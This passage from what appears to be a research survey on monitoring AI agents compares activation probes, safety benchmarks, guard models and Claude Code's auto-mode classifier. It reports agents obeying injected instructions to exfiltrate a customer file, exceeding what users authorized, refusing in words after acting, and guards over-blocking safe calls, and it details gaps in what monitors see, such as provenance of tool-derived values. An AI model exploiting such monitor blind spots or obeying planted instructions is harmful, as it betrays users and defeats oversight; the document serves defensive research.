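Tatsat and Shater used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and recorded runs from an NVIDIA dataset of tool calls. They averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens before each decision, so the probes' input did not include the call itself. They broke these states down into features that people can inspect, such as one that responds to passwords and logins. Probes on these features were somewhat less accurate than probes on the raw hidden states from the same dataset.

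The Tool-Risk probe had an accuracy of 90.3% with GPT-OSS on a test of 987 tool calls. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the calls were low-risk. The probe's results on high-risk calls are more informative. It identified 49 of 69, and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 calls as high-risk.

Even this result has limited practical value, because the researchers assigned the risk levels by keyword. A keyword rule can therefore find the risk level once the agent has written its call, and the probe's only advantage is that it can predict the level before then.

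The Tool-Need probe is more interesting because it can detect when an agent fails to call a tool it needs. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 test episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these 343 omissions. A log contains no event for a missing call, so the internal state provides evidence that an action record cannot. But the probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that required no tool, or 32% with Gemma. On a second benchmark, without retraining, it was correct at 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater conclude that an operator would have to reset the thresholds for a new set of tools.

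### TRACES

TRACES feeds the agent's trace to a separate observer model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B, and takes the observer's hidden state at each of the agent's actions. It tests a different way of reading the log, with no more access to the agent's internals than a person reading it would have, so it also works on agents whose internals are closed.

The system compares each hidden state with eight learned patterns, and a small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the results. After each action *t* it estimates

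q<sub>t</sub> = P(the whole run is unsafe | everything up to action t).

Training needs only one label per trace. The network learns to keep its risk estimate low throughout safe runs and to raise it gradually in unsafe ones, since the first actions of an unsafe run are often harmless. When the researchers instead labeled every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, TRACES gave an early warning in 87% of unsafe runs on ATBench, but the precision of its early alerts dropped from 76% to 57%.

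With the Llama observer, TRACES had 85.5% accuracy and 92% recall on complete ATBench traces, which together imply a false-positive rate of about 21%. It raised an alarm before the last step in 41% of unsafe runs, but this is a weak measure of warning time. In the invoice run, an alarm on event 5 would count as early because event 6 follows it, even if the file had already gone. An alarm raised by chance on event 2 would also count.

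A better measure is how well the scores separate safe from unsafe runs when the monitor has only part of each run. Li and colleagues calculate the AUC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps and average the results. With the Llama observer, TRACES averaged 0.78. A text classifier fine-tuned from the same Llama model averaged 0.63, although it gave early warnings in 55% of the unsafe runs, more than TRACES did.

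Some of this advantage comes from training on partial traces, which TRACES received and the text classifier apparently did not. Without this training, TRACES's average fell to 0.71, about halfway between the two original averages. The rest of the advantage is modest evidence that hidden states hold useful information missing from the same model's verdict.

Judging by the patterns it learned, TRACES may be better at detecting an agent that has gone astray than one that is stealing something. The pattern most strongly associated with unsafe runs involved an agent that received irrelevant web pages and carried on regardless. Among the steps that activated this pattern most, 97% came from unsafe runs. For a pattern that involved logging in and reaching sensitive accounts, the figure was 57%, barely above the share of unsafe runs in the benchmark.

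### DART

DART gives its score when a user message or tool result arrives, before the agent writes its next action. Let h<sub>i</sub> be the agent's hidden state before segment *i* of new context and h<sub>i+1</sub> the state after it. The researchers find a direction *u* that separates harmful changes from harmless ones. The score for one segment, and the running total, are

r<sub>i</sub> = (h<sub>i+1</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>) · u and A<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>0</sub> + … + r<sub>t</sub> = (h<sub>t+1</sub> − h<sub>0</sub>) · u.

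The intermediate states cancel, so the total depends only on the current state and the starting one. DART is in effect a probe on the current state. The accumulation happens inside the agent, because its hidden state already reflects everything in its context. The individual scores can still help trace an alarm to the segment that contributed most. With injected attacks, that segment was the injected text 78% to 83% of the time on five of the six models.

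The total, like the likelihood ratio in a sequential test, works only if it does not drift in safe runs. On Qwen3-8B, each harmless segment initially lowered it by nearly 13 points on average, enough to hide an attack in the middle of a run. Wang and colleagues corrected this by removing from *u* the directions in which hidden states move during ordinary tool use, such as the difference between a tool result and a user message. Recall on that model rose from 33% to 78%.

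The DART tests covered two benchmarks and six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each pairing of model and benchmark used 60 traces to find the direction, 40 to set the threshold and 80 for the final test. In MT-AgentRisk, where a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking turns, DART flagged every harmful run. Its false-positive rate averaged 12% per trace against an intended 10%, and ranged from 0% to 28%. In ASEval, where one or two harmful instructions appear in an otherwise ordinary run, DART flagged 60% to 85% of the harmful runs and none of the harmless ones. But each model had only 40 harmless runs, so DART could easily have raised no false alarms even if its true false-positive rate were a few percent.

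Most alarms in ASEval came at a sensible time. In 84% to 87% of the flagged runs, the total crossed the threshold at or after the first injected segment. In the rest, the alarm came while the content was still harmless, so it was a false alarm in a run that later became harmful. In the invoice run, a well-timed alarm would come when the invoice text arrives in event 3, before the agent opens the customer file.

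After an alarm, DART inserts a reminder that tells the agent not to continue. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. These figures count an attack as stopped if the agent's final response refuses. Cartagena and Teixeira found that an agent can refuse in words after making the forbidden call, so the real reduction may be smaller. The reminder can also make attacks more likely to succeed, because it quotes the suspicious passage. On a separate injection test, attacks aimed at stealing data succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 33% of runs without DART and 87% with it.

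Wang and colleagues also compared DART with AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules for individual tool calls. The rules never fired on the split-up attacks, since each call was permissible alone. But in a simulated Slack workspace, the rules blocked every injection attack for all six models, while DART missed some. The rules also blocked a large share of harmless runs on two of the models, and rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing on another set. A probe looks most useful where nobody can specify the forbidden calls in advance.

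### Which signal to read and when to decide

A monitor can read actions, reasoning, activations or all of them, and whichever it reads, it can decide after each token, before each action or at the end of the run. Tatsat and Shater's probes make one prediction from 32 tokens. DART reads the hidden state at the last token of a segment, which reflects all the tokens before it.

Suppose the call in event 5 is 40 tokens long and a probe scores each token. The operator could allow an alarm at any token, or wait for the complete call and decide once. Waiting has almost no downside, but it does not automatically reduce false alarms. If the monitor compares the highest of the 40 scores with the same threshold, it will flag exactly the calls it would have flagged token by token. The operator benefits from waiting only if the monitor combines the scores differently, for example by averaging them.

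The right step depends mainly on when someone can still intervene. A reply that the user reads as it appears may need a decision every few tokens, and a tool call needs one just before it runs. DART makes its decision after a tool result arrives and before the agent responds, which suits prompt injection because the agent has not yet acted on the planted text. Its early warning comes partly from this timing. A text-only monitor could give a score at the same point, but it would have to predict whether the agent will obey the instruction, and the content monitor of Pramod and colleagues could not distinguish an ignored instruction from an obeyed one. The agent's hidden state may already reflect how it will respond, which is the best reason to read activations at that point.

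## The events that agent-safety benchmarks record

Designers can measure a monitor's errors only on labeled runs, whether the monitor reads actions, reasoning or activations. Benchmark designers choose which events to record and whether to label the user's request, individual tool calls, the state the run leaves behind, or the whole run. The same run can count as safe under one choice and unsafe under another.

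### Early designs

Most early benchmarks tested agents, not the monitors that watch them. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, records an agent's tool calls without running any tools, and a language model makes up the result of each call. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to detect hazardous side effects of requests that seem harmless. Researchers don't have to build a banking system or a mail server for every test, but the results contain only what the simulating model writes.

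AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, gives the agent functions to call in a simulated workspace. It checks the workspace's final state and reports how often the agent completed the attacker's task and how often it completed the user's. AgentHarm gives the agent openly harmful requests and grades its tool use against criteria written for each task. It measures how often the agent refuses and how much of the harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries to comply but fails through incompetence looks partly safe.

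R-Judge comes closer to testing a monitor. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can recognize risk in recorded agent interactions. The model being tested reads a finished record and gives one verdict on the whole interaction.

Monitors are hard to compare in live environments because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so two monitors would be tested on different events. Newer benchmarks therefore use fixed traces.

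### A label on every call

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, turned several older benchmarks into a fixed set called TS-Bench. They recorded runs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks from AgentHarm, AgentDojo and two other collections, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentAlign, and labeled every tool call. For each call the monitor must compute

y<sub>t</sub> = f(a<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, u, T),

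where a<sub>t</sub> is the proposed action, H<sub>t</sub> the earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's request and *T* the tool descriptions, if there are any. The input leaves out the result of a<sub>t</sub>, so the label concerns what the agent is about to do. But a<sub>t</sub> includes any reasoning the agent wrote before the call. A monitor that does well on TS-Bench may therefore be relying partly on the agent's text.

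Each call has a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. Two other labels record whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call is connected to a prompt injection. Most benchmarks combine these into one label. Separate labels let a researcher check whether a monitor detected the unsafe call or only the harmful request.

| Source of the test runs | Calls | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
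|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 731 | 206 | 315 | 210 |
| ASB | 5,237 | 2,700 | 1,466 | 1,071 |
| AgentDojo | 1,220 | 868 | none | 352 |

The share of AgentHarm calls that are unsafe is 72% if the middle category, controversial, counts as unsafe, which Mou and colleagues call strict mode, and 29% if it counts as safe. In strict mode, a monitor that flagged every AgentHarm call would have an F1 of 0.84. GPT-4o scored 0.85, and ShieldAgent-THU, a guard model built for agents, scored 0.83. A monitor's F1 on this part of the benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can distinguish unsafe calls from safe ones.

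The AgentDojo calls are a better test because most of them are safe and the users' requests are innocent. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call, but its accuracy of 56% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe calls from AgentHarm but only 2% of those from AgentDojo. It can recognize an openly harmful request, which is often enough to classify an AgentHarm call correctly.

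### Labels made by editing

Chen and colleagues wanted labels that did not depend on anyone's judgment of a finished trace. They ran five models on the multi-step tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly, and kept only the runs that were entirely correct. For the first use of each tool in a run, they checked which of 12 kinds of fault would be plausible at that point. A program then inserted the fault, which determined the label, and deleted everything after it.

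The result, TraceSafe-Bench, has 90 traces for each kind of fault, or 1,080 in total, plus unedited traces as harmless examples.

| Domain | Kinds of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 | A tool's result orders the agent to reset the administrator's password |
| Privacy leakage | 3 | The agent passes a secret access key to a weather tool |
| Hallucination | 5 | The agent fills in a value that the user never gave |
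| Interface inconsistencies | 2 | The description of `delete_user` says that it adds a user |

More than half of the traces labeled unsafe (630 of 1,080) come from the last two domains. These traces show faulty software or careless tool use, with no attacker and often no harm.

Some labels are hard to defend even on those terms. In one published example, a user asks for a document named `project_summary.txt`, and the agent creates it. The edit removes the file name from the request, and the benchmark then labels the agent's sensible choice of name a hallucinated argument. In another, the edit marks the `lines` argument of the `tail` function as outdated, but the agent's call never uses that argument, and the trace is identical to the harmless original. GPT-5 mini judged both traces safe, and the benchmark counts both answers as errors. Chen and colleagues audited 10 traces per category with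 a security firm, but that audit would not necessarily catch such cases. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the unedited traces are safe in every setting.

These labels affect the main results. Asked simply whether a trace was safe, general-purpose models flagged nearly everything. GPT-5 mini flagged 92% of the unsafe traces and 83% of the harmless ones. Guard models had the opposite problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged every trace that leaked a user's personal information, 35% of those that leaked an access key, and at most 6.3% in each of the other ten categories. Averaged over the 12 categories, its recall was 14%. (The paper's own summary gives 19%, apparently because it averages in the accuracy on harmless traces.)

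Naming the possible faults helped some models but not others, so an operator can't assume that a more detailed prompt will improve a monitor. Qwen3-14B flagged 86% of harmless traces when it had to answer safe or unsafe. When it could choose between "benign" and the four domains, it flagged only 16% of them and still classified 83% of the unsafe traces correctly. Given the same choices, GPT-5 mini accepted 88% of the harmless traces but classified only about 10% of the unsafe ones correctly.

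Chen and colleagues also compared models' scores on TraceSafe-Bench with their scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.79 with a test of writing accurate text from structured data, and close to zero with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They conclude that guards fail mainly because they read structured data poorly. That may well be true, since a guard that can't follow nested fields can't judge a tool call. But many of the benchmark's faults are missing types, outdated arguments and mismatched descriptions, so models that read structured data well would score higher on it anyway. The correlation might be different for a set limited to injections and leaks.

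### One verdict for the whole trace

*AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a guard model for agents and a benchmark, ATBench. Each ATBench example is a complete trace containing the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. Each trace has one overall label, safe or unsafe. Unsafe traces have three more labels that describe the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the real-world harm.

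*ATBench* (2026) describes traces that were generated with a planning model, built in pairs of safe and unsafe versions, and all audited by people. Pairing is useful because it keeps a monitor from succeeding just by learning that traces about passwords tend to be unsafe. Long traces were also built with what the paper calls a delayed-trigger procedure, which suits harm whose cause comes well before its effect.

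ATBench has no labels for individual steps, so nobody can use it to check whether the early alarms TRACES raised were well timed. Even *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to judge single steps, uses ATBench to test verdicts on completed traces.

Two later versions cover more types of event. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adds sessions and skills for the OpenClaw agent, and shell commands, code patches, software dependencies and approvals for Codex. These additions give the monitor more evidence, but both versions keep the single verdict per trace, so the label is no more precise.

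### Decisions a user would want to check

An agent can make a bad decision without breaking any rule. For example, it might delete saved data during a cleanup when it was permitted to do so but the user wanted the data kept. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find such decisions in software engineering. The benchmark has three parts with 100 cases each.

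The FeedbackTrace part comes from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. Sun and colleagues found points where a user objected to something the agent had done, cut the record just before the objection, and asked monitors to identify the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence. A piece of evidence is either a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result. Unlike TS-Bench, this format includes the result of the decisive call.

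Models drafted the labels and people revised them. The revisions changed the evidence in 36 of the 100 sessions and the rating of how serious the decision was in 25. A benchmark that used only the drafts would have marked many correct answers wrong. In a second review, two people working independently agreed on 93 sessions.

Real objections are less artificial than edited traces, but using them restricts the set to decisions that a user noticed. If the user in the invoice run had never learned of event 5, there would be no objection and no label. Every FeedbackTrace session also contains a decision worth checking, so the main test cannot measure false alarms. Sun and colleagues examine those in a separate experiment.

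Given the raw record, the eight monitoring models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that groups each user demand with the actions and replies it led to. All eight models did better with the grouped record, and the range rose to 37–61%. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

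The other two parts contain no run. In SilentSwap, the monitor receives a program and its documentation, and must find five places where the code has been changed and no longer does what the documentation describes. After one such change, the code scores answers by similarity of meaning, although the documentation specifies an exact match. For each change, Sun and colleagues confirmed that the program's existing tests still passed and that a new test, written for that behavior, failed. Without the rearranged view, the best model, Kimi K3, scored 0.69 out of 1 for explaining the changes, and the worst scored 0.13. In SpecGAP, requirements are removed from the documentation, and the monitor must find behavior in the code that the documentation no longer specifies.

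SilentSwap shows that labels based on outcomes can be misleading, because a benchmark that accepted any program whose tests passed would have approved all 500 changes. It also shows that an agent's finished work can contain evidence that a monitor might overlook in a log of edits.

### Clicks and keystrokes

Benchmarks for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing also differ in whether they assess single steps or whole runs. According to Mou and colleagues, ShieldAgent-Bench labels each step of web browsing. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes ST-WebAgentBench as scoring each web run against an organization's policies after the run ends.

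If the agent in the invoice run used webmail, event 5 would become several events: opening a new message, typing the outsider's address, attaching customers.csv and clicking "Send". The click sends the message, so a step label belongs there, but the address and the file are in earlier steps. Labeling the whole run avoids this problem but doesn't identify the last moment to intervene.

### The formats side by side

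The table compares the benchmarks by what they record and what their labels describe.

| Benchmark | Events recorded | Unit labeled | Tools | Source of the label | Subject of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | tool calls after a harmful request | the run | simulated | criteria written for each task | the request, and how far the agent carried it out |
| AgentDojo | function calls and results | the run | simulated | a check of the final state | the outcome |
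| TS-Bench | the request, earlier calls and results, the next call | each call (7,188 for testing, 2,193 for training) | logs from simulated tools | annotation under written guidelines | the action, with separate labels for the request and for injection |
| TraceSafe-Bench | the request, tool descriptions, calls and results up to the fault | the step with the fault (1,080 unsafe traces) | executable test functions, edited without a rerun | the edit | the action, the tool's description or its result |
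| ATBench | requests, replies, calls and results | the trace | synthetic | the way designers built the trace, then a human audit | the run as a whole |
| FeedbackTrace | requests, replies, calls with results | one decision per session (100) | real | a user's objection, model drafts and human review | the action |
| SpecGAP and SilentSwap | none; documentation and code | 484 missing requirements, 500 changed behaviors | real code | deliberate changes, tests and human review | the finished work |

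FeedbackTrace is the only part that pairs real tools with a recorded run. Its 100 sessions cover only Python projects, so there is very little evidence about real tool use in finance, medicine or office work.

### The invoice run in three formats

The table applies each benchmark's rules to three versions of the invoice run and shows how far the verdicts can diverge. In the first version, the agent steals customers.csv as before. In the second, it reads the planted line, ignores it and sends only the summary. In the third, it tries to email customers.csv to the outsider, but the mail server rejects the address.

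| What happens | TS-Bench | TraceSafe-Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the file | events 4 and 5 unsafe, the rest safe | unsafe | attack succeeded |
| The agent ignores the planted line | every call safe | unsafe | attack failed |
| The mail server rejects the email | events 4 and 5 unsafe, the rest safe | unsafe | attack failed |

TraceSafe-Bench gives the same result each time because its trace stops at the poisoned invoice and doesn't record what the agent does next. For injections in tool results, the benchmark treats the planted text itself as the fault, which a guard should catch when it arrives. This is a reasonable test for a filter on incoming text. But if it were used to test whether a monitor can judge conduct, the content monitor of Pramod and colleagues would score well, even though it could not tell whether an agent had ignored or obeyed an instruction.

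TraceSafe-Bench might never include event 5 as a leak either. To keep its labels clear and reliable, it creates leaks only in tools that have no use for the sensitive data, such as a weather tool that receives an access key. An email tool has many legitimate reasons to carry a customer file, so this rule excludes theft by email, along with the other cases that are hardest to judge.

TS-Bench and AgentDojo score the rejected email differently. A developer who wants to know whether a defense as a whole protects the data can accept AgentDojo's result, since no data left the firm. An operator testing a monitor should prefer TS-Bench's label on the call, because the agent obeyed the attacker and only a wrong address prevented the theft. Event 4, reading the customer file, is more debatable. Annotators might label it controversial, in which case strict mode would count it as unsafe and the looser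 mode would not.

### Events missing from the record

A benchmark can test a monitor only on the evidence it records. Records in TS-Bench end before the final proposed call runs, so nobody can tell whether that call succeeded. This is realistic for a monitor that blocks calls before they run, but such records can't test a reviewer who must find out what damage an agent did. The annotation rules for FeedbackTrace treat a call without a confirmed result as proof only of an attempt.

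Arguments can also be incomplete, because logging software often shortens long fields. A harmful line near the end of a script would then be missing from the log, although the call would still appear. In FeedbackTrace, Sun and colleagues avoided this by making a test fail with an error if the record was too long for the model. For the two parts based on code, they compressed the model's working context once it reached 131,072 tokens. A monitor that scores well on complete arguments may do much worse on an operator's shortened logs.

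The benchmarks mostly omit network connections and processes. TraceSafe-Bench excludes plain system commands such as `ls` because they have no detailed descriptions to edit. The Codex version of ATBench includes shell commands, but not every command shows which processes it starts.

Boundary-Bench, the benchmark of Davidovich and colleagues, works at this lower level. It runs coding agents on 89 command-line tasks while the operating system restricts what they can do. A proxy limits network traffic, most of the file system is read-only, and the agent has no administrator rights. These limits also apply to every process the agent starts, so it can't escape them by launching a script. The benchmark measures lost performance rather than misuse. Under the strictest policy, the 12 agents' task completion rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points. The same mechanisms could also supply events for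 a safety benchmark, such as a blocked connection to an unknown server, which would itself be evidence.

The last gap is in long runs, and the two studies that examined length had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy held steady as traces grew and was higher with 15 or more steps than with five. They suggest that tool descriptions take up a smaller share of a longer trace, so the agent's behavior stands out more. In FeedbackTrace, three models given the raw record cited correct evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third.

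The position of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. A TraceSafe trace ends where the fault was inserted, so a model can concentrate on the last step however long the trace is. In FeedbackTrace, the decision can come much earlier, and the model has to search for it. The traces also differ in length. Chen and colleagues saw flat accuracy up to about 22,000 characters, perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 tokens, while the median length in the longest third of FeedbackTrace is about 86,000 tokens. An operator whose agents run for hours should give more weight to the decline.

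### Scores from different units

Llama Guard 3 illustrates how little a single recall figure means without its benchmark:

| Test set | Unit | Recall of Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench, AgentHarm runs (strict mode) | call | 81% |
| TS-Bench, AgentDojo runs | call | 22% |
| TS-Bench, ASB runs (strict mode) | call | 15% |
| TraceSafe-Bench | step with the fault | 14% |
| ATBench | trace | 5% |

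The three TS-Bench figures range from 15% to 81% even though they use the same unit, so the type of harm matters. The benchmarks also differ in the record they supply and in what they count as unsafe. The results therefore don't show that this guard is better at judging calls than traces.

A monitor's recall on the same runs can differ per call and per trace, because counting calls gives long runs more weight. Suppose a test has ten harmful traces, nine with one harmful call each and one with 31. A monitor that catches only the 31 calls in the long trace has a recall of 78% per call and 10% per trace. One that catches only the nine short attacks has a recall of 23% and 90%, so the ranking of the two monitors reverses when the unit changes. Converting one score into the other requires knowing how the harmful calls are distributed among the traces.

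The labels may also measure different things. *TRACE* (2026), which compresses long traces for safety checks and is unrelated to TRACES, notes that many tool-safety benchmarks test compliance with explicit constraints on tool calls. Its own labels cover evidence of real consequences anywhere in a long trace, including intentions that drift gradually. An agent could send an argument of the wrong type without harming anyone, or carry out a decomposition attack while following the rules for every call.

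False-positive rates are also hard to compare, because the benchmarks use different kinds of harmless examples. TraceSafe-Bench takes them from successful runs that nobody attacked. ATBench pairs safe traces with unsafe ones, which should make them harder to tell apart. TS-Bench includes harmless calls from runs under attack, such as event 6 of the invoice run, where the agent sends the user the summary just after the theft. If a monitor flagged event 5 and every later event, TS-Bench would count event 6 as a false positive, while ATBench would count the monitor as correct because it scores the run as a whole.

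Researchers could measure the effect of the labeling unit by labeling one set of traces per call, per trace and per outcome, then scoring the same monitor against each set of labels. Call labels can be combined into a trace label, for example by marking a trace unsafe if any of its calls is unsafe, but a trace label doesn't show which calls were unsafe. The AgentDojo part of TS-Bench is a good place to start, because Mou and colleagues labeled its calls and AgentDojo can check how each run ended.

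## What working monitors read

In a benchmark, every monitor gets the same record. Developers building a monitor for daily use must choose which events to give it, leaving out some to save time and others because an attacker or the agent could use them to mislead it. Guard models usually get the whole history, while the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code gets only part of it. Permission rules check only the call itself, and tracing tools record what happens once the call runs.

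### Guard models for single calls

TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained alongside TS-Bench, reads the whole history up to the proposed call. It writes a brief analysis and then predicts the benchmark's three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a planted instruction, and how safe the call is. For event 5 of the invoice run, the correct labels are harmless, connected and unsafe. For event 6, they are harmless, not connected and safe, even though the planted line is still in the history.

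During training, the model lost a third of its reward for each wrong judgment. Rewarding all three judgments gave a higher F1 and fewer false positives than rewarding the safety rating alone.

On the TS-Bench calls from AgentDojo, TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 7% of the safe ones. On the calls from AgentHarm, it caught 97% of the unsafe calls in strict mode but also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. Its highest accuracy, 95%, was on the ASB calls, but its training data included calls from other parts of ASB.

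The extra judgments also help the agent recover from an attack. Mou and colleagues built TS-Flow, which passes the guard's output to the agent instead of ending the run. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 1%, and the agent completed 43% of user tasks, up from 27%. With the same guard in a system that ends the run at an alarm, attacks were just as rare, but the agent completed only 21% of the tasks. In a test of planted instructions with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, attacks succeeded in 7% of cases when the agent received the guard's full output and in 26% when it received only the safety rating.

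### Training on traces and on steps

StepGuard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, can judge a proposed call or a finished trace. Its training data comes from a generator that writes an unsafe trace, cuts it just before the first unsafe action, and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses the risky action and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. The generator also writes a separate harmless trace that uses the same tools, so the guard can't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Adding these harmless traces raised F1 on the AgentHarm calls from 69.2 to 75.2.

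The finished model averaged an F1 of 83.3 on three benchmarks of whole traces and 84.1 on two sets of calls from TS-Bench. Qwen3.5, a general model about 100 times as large, scored 82.5 and 84.4.

*StepGuard* also reports that training a guard for whole traces can make it worse at judging single steps. AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 on traces than the Qwen3-4B model it started from (77.8 against 63.3), but a lower one on steps (61.1 against 69.2). The published accuracy and F1 on the AgentDojo calls make it possible to calculate what changed:

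| Model | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without guard training | about 62% | about 3% |
| AgentDoG, from the same model | nearly all | about 65% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | about 7% |
| StepGuard | about 99% | about 6% |

AgentDoG still flagged unsafe calls, but it also flagged most of the safe ones, probably because a planted instruction anywhere in the history made the whole run look unsafe. This matters little for a reviewer of finished traces, but a monitor that blocked 65% of the safe calls in a run under attack would leave the agent unable to work. TS-Guard had the reverse problem. It was trained on single calls, and its average F1 was 79.9 on steps but only 58.4 on traces. Operators should therefore choose a guard that has been tested on what it will judge, whether single steps or whole traces.

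StepGuard also worked well on AgentDojo as a live guard for an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, and the agent still completed 90.7% of its tasks. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm. The score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. StepGuard's training data is synthetic, and none of these tests used an attacker who adapts to the guard.

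A guard can also fail because it learned from text instead of actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks actions in several tiers, one of which uses a classifier trained to recognize prompt injections. When this classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 errors by labeling ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with full confidence. The default configuration sends those types of action to a different evaluator, and it blocked none of the 50. With a sample this small, the true false-positive rate could still be several percent.

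### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but unattended runs and agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK still start in manual mode.

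Many calls never reach the classifier:

| Type of call | Examples | Does the classifier check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that cannot change anything, and narrow patterns the user has approved | file reads, text search, code formatters | no |
| File writes and edits inside the project folder | changes to source code | no |
| Everything else | shell commands, web requests, outside tools, sub-agents, file changes outside the project | yes |

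Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because checking them would delay routine coding and because users can review them through version control. If the invoices and customers.csv were in the project folder, the agent could carry out events 2 to 4 of the invoice run without any check, and the classifier would make its first decision at event 5.

A user's own rules could open a much larger gap in monitoring. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

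### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its reasoning, its descriptions of its calls, and all tool results. The agent can't persuade the classifier that a risky action is safe, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier, because the classifier never sees the agent's text. Removing tool results also prevents an instruction planted in a file from influencing the classifier directly.

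At event 5, the classifier would see the user's request for an invoice summary and a call that sends customer records to a stranger. It could detect, without seeing the planted line, that the user never asked for this. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Showing it only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

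With this restricted view, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Payments would be harder still to check. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the bank details in the file, the payment call would look as legitimate as one with the correct details, because the account number comes from a tool result in both cases.

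Scripts raise a similar problem. The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by what it does, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier can find the contents in the earlier call that created the file. It has much less information about a script that was already in the project, because the contents would appear only in a tool result.

Other parts of the system compensate for some of this. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. The classifier also checks each instruction to a sub-agent before the sub-agent starts, because the instruction takes the place of a user message there and makes the task look authorized. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of its actions.

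By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the classifier some facts about the environment. The classifier receives the current state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work. The system checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it. Ordinary software supplies these facts, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them.

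### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
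|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. It can't catch calls the first stage missed, because those have already gone through.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so a given false-positive rate is far more tolerable than if every alarm ended the session.

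### Checking Anthropic's error rates

The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, so it represents about 40 blocked calls. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the calls the classifier evaluated is higher.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session in which the classifier checks 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

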